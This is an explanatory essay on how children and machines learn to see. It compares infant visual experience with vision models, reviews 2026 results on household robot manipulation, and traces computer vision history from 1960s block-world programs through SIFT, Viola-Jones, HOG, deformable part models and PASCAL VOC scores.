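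The view also changes slowly. A ball on the floor usually stays in sight for several seconds, so a model can learn its name even if the transcript's timing is slightly off. Vong and Lake think this is one reason automatic transcripts worked nearly as well as manual ones. But an hour of such video contains far fewer distinct examples than frames.

The recordings don't capture how blurry a baby's vision is in the first months, because they begin at about five or six months and the camera records a sharp picture however poorly the child can see. This may matter, because *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* found that a neural network benefited from starting its training on blurred pictures.

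Toddlers also create many of their own views by picking things up. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, recorded children and their parents playing with 24 toys. The children's views of the toys they attended to varied more than the adults' did. Image classifiers trained on a simulated version of this variety did better, even on ordinary pictures taken from an onlooker's position.

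Speech often does not refer to anything in view. Frank and colleagues used a Gemini model to classify whether each utterance referred to something visible in its frame, and 10% were classified as doing so. A comparison with human judgements suggested that the true figure is nearer 16%. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), which covers 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children, also found that good matches between speech and what was in view were sparse, though its transcripts had an error rate of about 35%.

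When Frank and colleagues trained their best model only on the matching pairs, its score rose from 81.6% to 88.8%. Including the rest of the speech therefore lowered the score on this test, although it brought the word relationships the model learned closer to the ones people recognize. No one picks out the matching tenth of the pairs for children, but they can use clues that these models don't, such as where the speaker is looking or pointing.

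The number of good matches may also explain why models learn more from some children's recordings than from others. Vong and Lake counted 9,320 well-matched pairs for the boy in the original study, whose model did best. But the other two children had similar numbers of pairs, 3,514 and 3,223, and their models scored 49% and 43%, so something else must have contributed. Three children are too few to identify it.

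### Why children may need less

Part of the gap may be due to missing data. No one has recorded 13,000 hours from one child, so no model has trained on that much. But adding more SAYCam recordings improved results only slightly, and models trained on equal amounts of captioned photographs did better, which suggests that more hours alone would not be enough.

One possible reason is that children have a better method of learning. Aw and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the method matters. Their model is given one complete frame and a tenth of a later one, and has to fill in the rest, so it must work out how things have moved. It did much worse when they hid equal shares of both frames instead. The EgoBabyVLM Challenge tests the importance of method directly for language. If a model trained only on BabyView with a new method came close to the scores of web-trained models, that would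 show that the old methods had been the main obstacle. Continued failure would be less informative, because the right method might not have been found yet.

Evolution may also have given children a head start. Aw and colleagues wrote the procedures that extract depth or outlines from their model's predictions. One procedure, for example, finds an object by having the model predict what would happen if a small patch moved, then checking what else moves with it. Without these procedures, the model did only about as well as other self-supervised models. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have built similar circuits into the brain, while experience supplies the content. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, which is enough for procedures of this kind but far too little to specify every connection in the brain.

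The two-month-olds whose brains already responded differently to different categories had probably been awake for only about 500 hours, with blurred vision. They may have been born with a head start, but 500 hours is also enough time to learn a lot. Researchers can separate the effects of inheritance and experience in animals by controlling everything a newborn sees. Justin Wood raised newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, and the chicks recognised it from new angles. In 2023 he and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated views from such a chamber, and the networks learned to do the same. Chicks may therefore not need much inherited knowledge of objects, at least for this ability.

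Active exploration could help children learn in two ways, by producing better views and by letting them choose what to find out next. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) provides evidence for the first. It used recordings of 38 toddlers and their caregivers to compare models trained on what toddlers looked at, what adults looked at, random parts of the scene and pictures without eye movements, and found that the toddlers' gaze was useful for learning about objects. But every model trained on head-camera video already benefits from the child's choices of where to go and what to pick up, so exploration can explain the remaining gap only if making those choices also helps the child learn.

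An experiment with kittens suggests that controlling what one sees can itself help learning. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its paws by sight and avoid a drop. The other caught up within days once it could walk freely. The experiment tested movement rather than recognition, but the same design would work for models. One model would control a simulated head and hands, while a second received exactly the same images. If the first needed fewer images to learn to recognise objects, that would show that choosing what to look at helps learning, apart from the images it produces.

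Children also feel, hear and sense their own movement. A child who turns a cup in her hands gets information about its shape from touch and sight at once. In 2011 Held and colleagues tested five children who had gained sight through surgery. At first the children could hardly pick out by sight an object they had just felt, but they improved within days. People can therefore learn to link the two senses quickly, though this does not show that touch improves vision. A second kind of input doesn't always help machines. When Lin and colleagues trained vision encoders together with speech or captions, the encoders gained little and often got worse at recognising objects.

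Researchers could test several of these explanations with a simulated infant. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026) describes software that generates what an infant would see and feel while interacting with an adult. Researchers can vary the sharpness of the infant's vision and control its eye and head movements separately. They could train the same model with and without touch, early blur, or control over its gaze, and see which change reduces the amount of experience it needs. Simulated homes are likely to be tidier than real ones, so researchers would also have to confirm any advantage using recordings of real children.

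## Seeing well enough to act in a home

Children learn to see partly by handling things, which is one of the skills in which machines are furthest behind them. By late 2026 robots could cross a room reliably, and a few had done chores in homes they had not been in before. But they often failed to pick things up, put them in the right place or detect that something had gone wrong. Poor vision explains some of these failures, but many others come from how the robot uses what it sees.

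### What a grasp demands of vision

A rough answer to a question about a picture is often good enough. "The glass is next to the plate" is true whether the gap is two centimetres or five, but a gripper that closes two centimetres to one side knocks the glass over. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), points out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

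The low resolution of the pictures that models work from makes this harder. Suppose a camera shows a strip of table 60 centimetres wide, and software shrinks the picture to 256 pixels across. Each pixel then covers 2.3 millimetres, and each patch of 8 by 8 pixels is about 19 millimetres wide. An encoder can still record where an edge lies within a patch, but training it only to name things does little to make it do so.

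A robot also needs information that the picture doesn't contain. To grasp a cup, its fingers have to close around the back, which the camera can't see. A towel has no fixed shape, so recognising one doesn't reveal where its corners are. Many depth cameras work by sending out infrared light and measuring what comes back. They fail on glass because much of the light passes through it and returns from whatever is behind.

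A robot in a home also needs to react quickly. A cup that slides off a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. The largest version of Google's RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, could send only one to three commands per second, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. A smaller successor, π0 from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, computes one second of movement in 73 milliseconds, but a robot that completes all of that movement before looking again will miss anything that happens in the meantime. General language models are far slower. GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds between movements, and Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block into a bowl covered with paper, a task that a specialised model completed in seven seconds.

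### How errors add up over a chore

Suppose a robot has to move eight dishes from a table to a dishwasher, and each dish takes five steps: finding it, reaching for it, gripping it, carrying it and setting it down. That makes 40 steps. If each step works with probability $p$, and the robot notices and repairs a share $r$ of its failures, it finishes the chore with probability

$$P = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^{40}.$$

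If each step of a 40-step task works 95% of the time, a robot that repairs no failures will finish the task about 13% of the time. If it repairs four out of five failures, it will finish about 67% of the time, the same as if each step worked 99% of the time without repairs. Repairing failures also depends on vision, because the robot has to see, for example, that a plate is no longer in its hand.

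### Steps, falls and grasps in the second year

Toddlers also make plenty of errors. In 2012 Karen Adolph and colleagues reported that 12- to 19-month-olds, filmed during free play, took an average of 2,368 steps and fell 17 times per hour, or about once every 139 steps. If falls came at random, a toddler would have slightly less than an even chance of taking 100 steps without falling.

Falls do toddlers little harm, however. In a 2021 study of 563 falls, Danyang Han and Adolph found that infants fussed after only about 4% and were usually playing again within seconds. A heavy humanoid robot that falls may break something or hurt someone, so it must fall much less often than a toddler to be acceptable in a home.

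Infants also get a lot of practice with their hands. Orit Herzberg and colleagues (2022) filmed 40 infants aged 13 to 23 months at home for four hours each and counted 10,015 episodes of handling an object, or roughly 60 per infant per hour. Half the episodes lasted less than 10 seconds, and the infants moved between dozens of toys and household objects. The study counted handling rather than attempts to grasp, so it doesn't give a success rate to compare with a robot's.

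Children learn to place objects precisely later than they learn to pick them up. In 2007 Helena Örnkloo and Claes von Hofsten published a study in which children aged 14 to 26 months tried to push blocks through holes of the same shape. The youngest understood what to do and kept trying, but mostly failed. Children were more likely to succeed when they turned the block the right way before it reached the hole, which older children did more often. So a robot that can't fit a tube into a rack is failing at something a one-year-old would also find hard, though a one-year-old can easily pick up the tube.

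Robots are now good at walking. According to Understanding Robots, one ran the 100 metres in less time than the human world record at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, although the robots in that race ran into a barrier at the end instead of stopping. Unfamiliar surroundings can still cause trouble. A robot made by Fauna Robotics could walk on almost every surface but had trouble on one particularly rough carpet.

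### A humanoid that can't load a washing machine

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test named AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1. In the test, which Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, nine general language models took turns controlling a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. The models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for itself. The room layouts, lighting and other details were new in the scored attempts.

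GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. The scores include partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Newer versions did much better than those they replaced. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 25 points more than GPT-6 Astra (46.1), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 28 points more than Claude Fable 5.1 (29.1).

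All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse without moving them. Astra also got full marks on tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack. The robot could move a box onto a shelf only by pressing it between its palms. In a separate experiment, seven of the models, including Astra, broke a dish at least once, although they had been warned that it was fragile.

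A toy piano has narrow keys, so Astra could evidently get a hand to a small target. Pressing a key takes one brief contact, whereas grasping requires keeping several contacts balanced while the object moves. The simulation may explain part of the difficulty, because friction and contact are among the hardest things to simulate correctly, and cloth is harder still. The test included no specialised robot models, which might have grasped better.

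### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested 30 specialised robot models, many of them vision-language-action models, on 42 simulated tasks with a two-armed robot. It compared the models with three experts who operated the same simulated robot using virtual-reality equipment.

| Kind of task | Best model in this category | Expert operators |
|---|---|---|
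| Familiar tasks, half of them in changed scenes | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precise placing and inserting | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences of steps | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Remembering what is out of view | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| New instructions that need familiar skills | 1.7% | 79.8% |

No model led in every category. The best overall, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, averaged 8.8%, compared with 76% for the experts. The models did worst when the instruction was new, even though the training examples included the necessary movements.

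GPT-6 Astra had almost the opposite weakness. According to Understanding Robots, it did very well on tasks that require general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. The strongest specialised models were better at precise movements but couldn't cope when a task's meaning changed. Astra briefly had the highest average because many of the 42 tasks depended on understanding meaning. A few more tasks requiring precise movements might have put another model first, so the ranking depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the models.

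Chen and colleagues tested ten of the specialised models on real robots, giving each model ten attempts at each of 18 tasks. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did best, succeeding in 12.8% of its attempts. It stacked bowls in six attempts out of ten and stood bottles upright in five, but it never plugged in a charger or hung up the mugs. Expert operators using the same kinds of robot arm succeeded in every attempt. They each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training examples, so their results show what the arms can do rather than what an ordinary person could do with them.

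Systems score much higher on easier tests. *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*, an article about Stanford University's AI Index in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, reports that the best systems succeed nearly 90% of the time on RLBench, a set of simple simulated tasks. They succeed 12.4% of the time on BEHAVIOR-1K, which simulates household activities more realistically.

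### What worked by early 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed the best robot for each of 14 tasks. They considered how reliable, fast and expensive each robot was, and whether it could also do its task in new places and with new objects.

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |
| In pilot use | delivering food; transporting a person through a building |
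| Works in the laboratory | folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom; sorting packages |
| Works in the laboratory with serious limits | cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish; watering plants; connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects |
| Early research | cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |

Robots did best where people could arrange the surroundings or where small errors did no harm. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that picking robots in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time. Underwater vehicles work in harsh conditions, but they mostly film and measure and rarely touch anything. Homes have neither advantage, since they change constantly and most chores involve contact.

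Reliability depended on the object, even within one chore. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%. Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans, and its robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt. A Unitree G1 robot that watered plants sometimes poured water onto the leaves and floor.

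Rivière and Denain identify transfer to new settings as the main obstacle. In most demonstrations, the robots had practised in the same place with the same objects. Physical Intelligence's robot could turn a key in a lock, for example, but it brought the key into position without looking at the keyhole, probably because it had learned where that particular lock was.

### Homes the robots had never entered

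Figure, a California company that makes humanoids, ran the largest trial in unfamiliar homes. Its founder, Adcock (2026), announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a new model, Helix 2.5. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists the robots' three chores: collecting scattered toys and other things in a basket, folding towels and putting them away, and making beds. Only a fully completed chore counted as a success, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

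In blind evaluation, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Figure also tested a model with the same hardware and practice at the three chores, but without earlier training on Index, the company's large collection of human behaviour data. That model succeeded 9% of the time.

The homes and objects were new to the robots, but the robots had trained on the chores elsewhere. Figure chose the chores, ran the trials and published the results itself. It released four hours of video, but no independent researchers have reviewed the results. The difference between 9% and 56% is probably more informative than the 56% alone, since the company says it kept everything else the same. No single chore made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from extra practice at the three chores,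 although 1.9% of a very large collection can still be a lot of practice.

The dishwasher calculation gives an idea of what such an improvement involves. If each chore had 40 steps, a 9% success rate would mean that about 6% of steps ended in a failure the robot didn't repair. A 56% success rate would mean about 1.4%. To complete 95% of its chores, the robot would have to cut this to about 0.13%, or one step in 800.

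Another California company, Sunday Robotics, has reported far higher reliability at a single chore. Its wheeled robot, Memo, folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with a success rate of 99.1%, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). This figure also comes from the company itself. The clothes ranged from baby garments about 40 centimetres long to 8XL shirts. Memo first learned from people wearing gloves with the same shape and sensors as its hands, and then a fleet of robots practised in the company's offices and learned from their mistakes. Sunday says that Memo is also learning to vacuum, tidy toys, fasten zips and make coffee, but isn't yet reliable at any of them.

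Laundry suits robots well because mistakes do little harm. A shirt doesn't break, and if the gripper misses it, the robot can try again. A robot with a 99% success rate on shirts could do much worse with wine glasses. 1X, which is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot named NEO, lets owners schedule a remote human expert to supervise the robot during unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

Chores that span several rooms also require memory. Alper Canberk, a researcher at Sunday Robotics, gives the example of a robot carrying a plate from the dining table to a dishwasher it can't see when it sets out. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, he says many robot models work well over short periods but have little effective memory. V-JEPA 2 had similar trouble keeping track of a hidden ball, although a robot can avoid part of the problem by carrying a map. Canberk's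 team made 3D scans of more than 500 homes and trained its model to use such scans as a lasting guide. He says this helped the model in homes it had not seen before.

### How much of the failure is vision

A robot that drops a glass may have misjudged where the glass was, or it may have located the glass correctly but moved badly. Researchers can find out which by changing one part of the system and leaving the rest alone.

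Robocurve, an independent group that tests robot models, changed the controls. It had Astra direct real robot arms to stand three bottles upright, first with the original control software and then with new tools that let the model adjust the speed of movement and send several commands without waiting for another reply from itself. Laurente-Ticong reports the results:

| | Original controls | New controls |
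|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The model was the same in both conditions, so Astra's vision must have been good enough for this task, at least when the controls used it efficiently. If the new controls had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. However, the model was allowed the same number of calls in both conditions, so if it wasted fewer on small movements, it had more left to look again and correct itself. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing the bottles more often at the right moments.

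The opposite experiment is to give the robot more accurate information about where objects are. In 2018, OpenAI tried this with a robot hand that had learned in simulation to turn a block to one requested position after another. The real hand averaged about 19 turns in a row when a motion-tracking system measured the block's position very accurately, and about 15 when it relied on ordinary cameras. In simulation, with exact positions, the average was about 43. More accurate tracking thus made a modest difference, or perhaps none, since there were only ten trials of each kind. Moving from simulated to real physics lowered the average far more.

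Transparent objects give the opposite result. In 2020 Shreeyak Sajjan and colleagues published ClearGrasp, a method that estimates the true shape of a transparent object and corrects the depth camera's measurements. It raised a robot's success rate from 12% to 74% with a two-fingered gripper, and from 64% to 86% with a suction cup, which needs less exact information. The arm and grippers stayed the same, so poor vision had caused most of the two-fingered gripper's original failures.

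The answer therefore depends on the task, and both examples are older than today's vision-language-action models. RoboDojo's results show signs of both problems. When Chen and colleagues changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects, the score of Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA fell from 22.0 to 1.6. New lighting doesn't change how an arm has to move, so much of that drop probably came from vision, although the new objects may also have needed different grips. The score of Spatial Forcing, a model with extra training in three-dimensional layout, fell less, from 21.3 to 7.0.

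In the precise tasks, though, Chen and colleagues attribute many failures to trouble correcting mistakes rather than to misunderstanding. In one task, the robot must pass a key from one hand to the other and push it into a lock. Many models failed to hand over the key or line it up and then made the pushing movement anyway. Their cameras may well have shown the problem. But the models had learned a sequence of movements and didn't check whether one had worked before starting the next, unlike a toddler, who looks at a block she has missed and reaches again.

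In Anthropic's tests on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the best general language model succeeded only 5.5% of the time when it controlled the arm directly, while a specialised model reached 86%. Language models did far better when they supervised a specialised model, although the pair still did worse than the specialised model alone. The specialised model supplies better sight for the purpose as well as better control, because it has its own vision encoder, trained to guide movement. The improvement therefore doesn't show that language models see well enough and lack only motor skill. Direct control has also improved quickly. Robocurve found that success at putting a block into a bowl rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with GPT-6 Astra.

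A more decisive test would be fairly simple to run, because the simulator behind RoboDojo records exactly where every object is. Researchers could train the same models with those positions as an extra input, and any rise in success would show how much the models' failures depend on locating things. If a model still made the motion of pushing a key into a lock when the key was missing, better vision wouldn't fix that failure.

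### Doing without touch

People rely on touch as soon as their fingers meet an object. In 1984 Roland Johansson and Göran Westling found that adults adjust their grip to a slippery surface within about a tenth of a second of touching it, and that they adjust less well when their fingertips are numb. A camera can show that a glass is slipping only once it has visibly moved, and the gripper often blocks the view.

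Many robots have little or no sense of touch, and they can do more without it than experts expected. A roboticist who devised a series of household challenges for humanoids assumed that a robot would need to measure force to turn a key or spread peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he learned that Physical Intelligence's robots did both by vision alone, after training on more demonstrations. But the robots weren't very reliable, with an average success rate of about 52% on these challenges, according to Rivière and Denain.

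The experts who operated RoboDojo's simulated robot presumably felt little or nothing of what it touched, yet they completed 76% of the tasks. The lack of touch therefore can't explain most of the gap in performance between them and the best model. It may explain some of the experts' failures, since they did worst on the tasks that required precision, at 64%.

Touch probably matters most for small or fragile things that the hand hides from the camera. Figure's latest robot has touch sensors and palm cameras. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, these let the robot take out single pills and measure doses with a syringe, which it could not do before. Because the robot gained both at once, the demonstrations don't show how much of the improvement came from touch and how much from a better view.

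## Why computer vision advanced slowly from the 1960s to 2011

In 1966 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to build a program by the end of August that could recognise tools and cups. Programs could already find simple solids in photographs, and extending them to everyday objects seemed to need only steady work. More than 40 years later, programs still recognised everyday objects poorly.

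### Blocks on a table

Roberts (1963), in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, an MIT doctoral thesis, presented one of the first programs that worked out a three-dimensional scene from a photograph. Mackworth (1976), in *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems*, explains how it worked. One part of the program turned the photograph into a line drawing. Another part tried to account for the lines with three solid models, a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism, which it could stretch, turn and join together:

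1. It looked for a group of regions in the drawing with the right number of sides for one of the models.
2. It paired at least four corners in the drawing with corners of the model, and calculated how to stretch and turn the model so that they coincided.
3. If the fit was poor, it tried another model. If the fit was good, it deleted the lines it had explained and started again with the rest.

The program calculated the viewpoint, so it didn't need a stored picture of a brick from every side. But it could describe only objects made of those three shapes.

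*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set out a plan to build "a significant part of a visual system" at MIT that summer. This was a smaller aim than solving vision in a few months, as the project is often described, but the timetable was still ambitious. In July, the program would divide pictures into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The objects would be balls, bricks and cylinders that didn't overlap, with evenly coloured or textured faces and a plain background. In August, the group would move on to complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

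The step from July to August was much bigger than it looks. A change of colour on a plain brick marks the edge of a face, but on a cigarette packet it may only mark the edge of a letter. A program has to distinguish between these changes before it can find the faces, but it needs the faces to identify the object.

### What a line can mean

Some researchers put this problem aside by starting from perfect line drawings. Adolfo Guzman's program SEE (1968) used rules about the shapes of junctions to decide which regions belonged to the same object. People kept finding drawings on which the rules failed, so the rules kept changing. Mackworth thinks this points to a basic flaw. The rules concerned shapes in the drawing, but whether two surfaces belong to one object depends on the scene it depicts.

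In 1971 David Huffman and Max Clowes independently proposed asking what each line depicts. In their world of flat-faced solids, a line can have four meanings. It can be an edge that points towards the viewer, an edge that points away, or the border of a surface that hides something, with the hiding surface on one side of the line or the other. A drawing of a cube has nine lines, so there are

$$4^9 = 262{,}144$$

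ways to label it. Nearly all of them are impossible. Where two lines meet in an L, only 6 of the 16 combinations can occur at a real corner, and where three meet in a Y, only 5 of 64 can. A line must also mean the same thing at both ends. For the cube, these rules leave just four interpretations: it is floating, standing on a floor, or attached to a wall on one side or the other.

David Waltz extended the method in 1972 to cover shadows and the cracks between touching blocks. This raised the number of labels from 4 to 53, and he listed 3,256 possible corners. To keep the search manageable, his program removed any corner that was incompatible with every possible corner at a neighbouring junction, and repeated this until it could remove no more.

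The method worked well, but only for scenes whose corners someone had listed in advance. The list did not cover a cup, whose left and right outlines are places where a smooth surface curves out of sight, rather than edges of the cup. These outlines move across the surface as the viewer moves. Photographs also rarely produce clean drawings, because some edges are too faint to detect and some strong lines are only shadows or printed patterns.

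### Lighthill's objections and Marr's stages

The mathematician James Lighthill spent two months reviewing artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council, and his survey appeared in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues. His most general objection was that the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows far faster than the amount of knowledge, a problem called the combinatorial explosion. A method that works for coloured blocks on a table may therefore fail in a kitchen, even on a much faster computer. He thought programs succeeded only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about one narrow problem.

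Lighthill was also discouraged by how much computer time it took to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes, even against a fairly plain background. He thought recognising handwritten characters was "completely out of reach". John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. Lighthill was right that the block programs wouldn't grow into general vision, but he was wrong about handwriting, which computers began to read within two decades. His report damaged British funders' confidence in the field for almost ten years.

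David Marr, who worked at MIT in the 1970s, wanted researchers to establish what a visual system has to compute, and why an image contains enough information for it, before they wrote programs. In his book *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death, he divided the work into stages:

- The primal sketch records where brightness changes, as edges, bars and blobs.
- The 2½-D sketch gives the distance and slope of each visible surface from the viewer's position, using clues such as stereopsis, motion and shading.
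- The 3-D model describes the object's own form, for example a person as a set of jointed cylinders, and the system compares this with models in memory.

The first two stages don't require the system to identify the object, which avoids the difficulty with the cigarette packet. The 3-D model also stays the same when the viewer moves. But each stage depends on the one before. If the edge detector marks shadows as edges, the surfaces and cylinders will be wrong too. No one found a reliable way to get from a photograph of an ordinary room to a good 3-D model. In *The Next Frontier in AI*, Li (2025) says the object models of this period were "mathematically beautiful, but they didn't work". The caricature experiments showed that toddlers recognise objects reduced to a few simple volumes, but someone had already extracted the volumes for them.

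### One cup, billions of pictures

Li writes that a cat can appear in infinitely many ways, depending on lighting, background and viewing angle. Even a rough count for a single cup gives an enormous number. Suppose that a program distinguishes 400 viewing directions (roughly one every 10 degrees), 36 tilts of the camera, 10 sizes, 100 positions in the picture, 20 kinds of lighting and 50 ways in which other things can hide part of the cup. The number of combinations is

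$$400 \times 36 \times 10 \times 100 \times 20 \times 50 = 14.4\ \text{billion}.$$

A computer that could check a million stored pictures per second would need four hours to go through all the pictures needed for one rigid cup against an unchanging background. Cups with other shapes would need more pictures, as would a towel, which changes shape whenever someone picks it up.

Hand-written rules have trouble with the same variety. The rule "a cup has a handle at the side" fails when the handle points away from the camera, and "the rim is an ellipse" fails when a plate covers half of the rim. Each exception needs another rule, and several exceptions can occur in the same image.

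A program can avoid much of this by searching every position and size separately and assuming the camera is upright, which reduces the number of combinations from 14.4 billion to 400,000. Most successful methods of the 2000s did this. They dealt with much of the remaining variety by describing a picture in numbers that change little when the light changes or a part moves slightly.

### Features designed by hand

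Researchers call such numbers features. Many are based on gradients, which measure how much and in which direction brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A brighter lamp makes the whole cup brighter but changes few of these directions.

David Lowe's SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform, 1999) takes a greyscale picture and finds spots that stand out from their surroundings. It does this at several levels of blur so that it can find the same spots when the object is nearer or further away. It divides the area around each spot into a 4 by 4 grid and adds up the brightness gradients in eight directions in each square, which gives a list of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers per spot. To find a particular cereal box in a photograph, a program looks for spots with lists similar to the box's and checks that their arrangement fits the box. This can work even if half the box is out of sight.

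SIFT was very good at finding the same patterned object or place again, and people used it to join photographs into panoramas. It was less useful for recognising a kind of object, because two mugs with different prints share few spots and a plain white mug has hardly any. A common solution was to sort the spots into a fixed set of "visual words" and train a classifier on how often each word appeared in a picture. This discards the arrangement of the parts, so the wolf and elephant of a visual anagram, which consist of the same pieces, would produce almost the same counts.

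Paul Viola and Michael Jones published their face detector in 2001. It examines small windows of a greyscale picture, at every position and many sizes, and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. The eyes, for instance, are usually darker than the cheeks. To do this quickly, it first makes a table $I$ in which each entry is the sum of all pixels above and to the left of a point. It can then get the sum for any rectangle from the table's values at the four corners:

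$$\text{sum} = I_{\text{bottom right}} - I_{\text{top right}} - I_{\text{bottom left}} + I_{\text{top left}}$$

A learning algorithm chose the most useful comparisons and arranged them in a series of tests, and the program discarded a window as soon as it failed one. Ten tests that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of everything else would together keep about 90% of faces but only 0.0006% of everything else. The detector drew a box around each face and processed 15 small pictures per second on an ordinary computer. From about 2005, manufacturers built face detection into compact cameras. The method suits faces seen from the front because their light and dark areas, unlike those of chairs, are always in much the same places.

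Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs designed HOG (histograms of oriented gradients, 2005) to find pedestrians. It divides a window of 64 by 128 pixels into small cells, adds up the gradients in nine directions in each cell, and adjusts the results for local contrast. The program multiplies each of the resulting 3,780 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products, and detects a person if the total is high enough. The method worked well for people standing upright, but a single template fits a crouching person poorly.

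Deformable part models, which Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues introduced in 2008, allow the parts to move. They combine a coarse HOG template for the whole object with finer templates for its parts. The score for an object at position $x_0$ is roughly

$$\text{score}(x_0) = R(x_0) + \sum_i \max_{x_i}\bigl[P_i(x_i) - d_i(x_i)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ measures how well the whole-object template fits, $P_i$ measures how well part $i$ fits at position $x_i$, and $d_i$ is a penalty that grows as the part moves away from its usual place. Suppose a horse's head scores 1.2 in its usual place and 2.0 a little lower down, where the penalty is 0.4. The model uses the lower place, which contributes 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6, so it can still recognise a grazing horse. It outputs a list of boxes with scores. People only had to draw a box around each whole object in the training images, and the algorithm found useful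 parts by itself. The idea of movable parts goes back to the 1970s, as *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) notes, but the early versions had neither modern features nor machine learning.

### Detection scores from 2007 to 2012

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge was an annual contest that used photographs from the website Flickr. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, review its rules and results. In the detection contest, programs had to draw boxes around objects of 20 kinds, including people, cows, buses and chairs. A box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one:

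$$\frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that either box covers}} > 0.5$$

A box of the right size could be off to one side by almost a third of its width. For a glass 7 centimetres wide, that is an error of more than 2 centimetres, which is too large for a robot to grasp the glass.

The score for each kind of object, average precision, is high if a program finds most of the objects and is more confident about its correct boxes than its false ones. These are the best averages over the 20 kinds in each year, rounded to whole numbers:

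| Year | Pictures for training | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5,011 | 17% |
| 2008 | 4,332 | 23% |
| 2009 | 7,054 | 28% |
| 2010 | 10,103 | 37% |
| 2011 | 11,540 | 41% |
| 2012 | 11,540 | 41% |

Scores clearly rose until 2011 and then stopped rising, although the years are not strictly comparable because the test pictures changed and, in 2010, the organisers changed how they calculated the score. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) also describes detection as having reached a plateau, with complicated combinations of many features and methods performing best.

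The gains had come largely from additions to the part model. Everingham and colleagues report that Felzenszwalb's teams were joint winners in 2008 and 2009 and that many others built on their published code. The 2010 winners added a texture feature and more information about the surroundings. The 2012 winners searched differently, first dividing the picture into regions that might be objects, but they still relied on hand-designed features.

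Household objects were among the hardest for programs to recognise. In 2012 the best score of any program was 65% for aeroplanes and 59.4% for motorbikes, but 32.1% for bottles, 22.8% for potted plants and 19.5% for chairs. Chairs vary greatly in shape and are often partly hidden by people, tables or other chairs.

### Networks that learned to read digits

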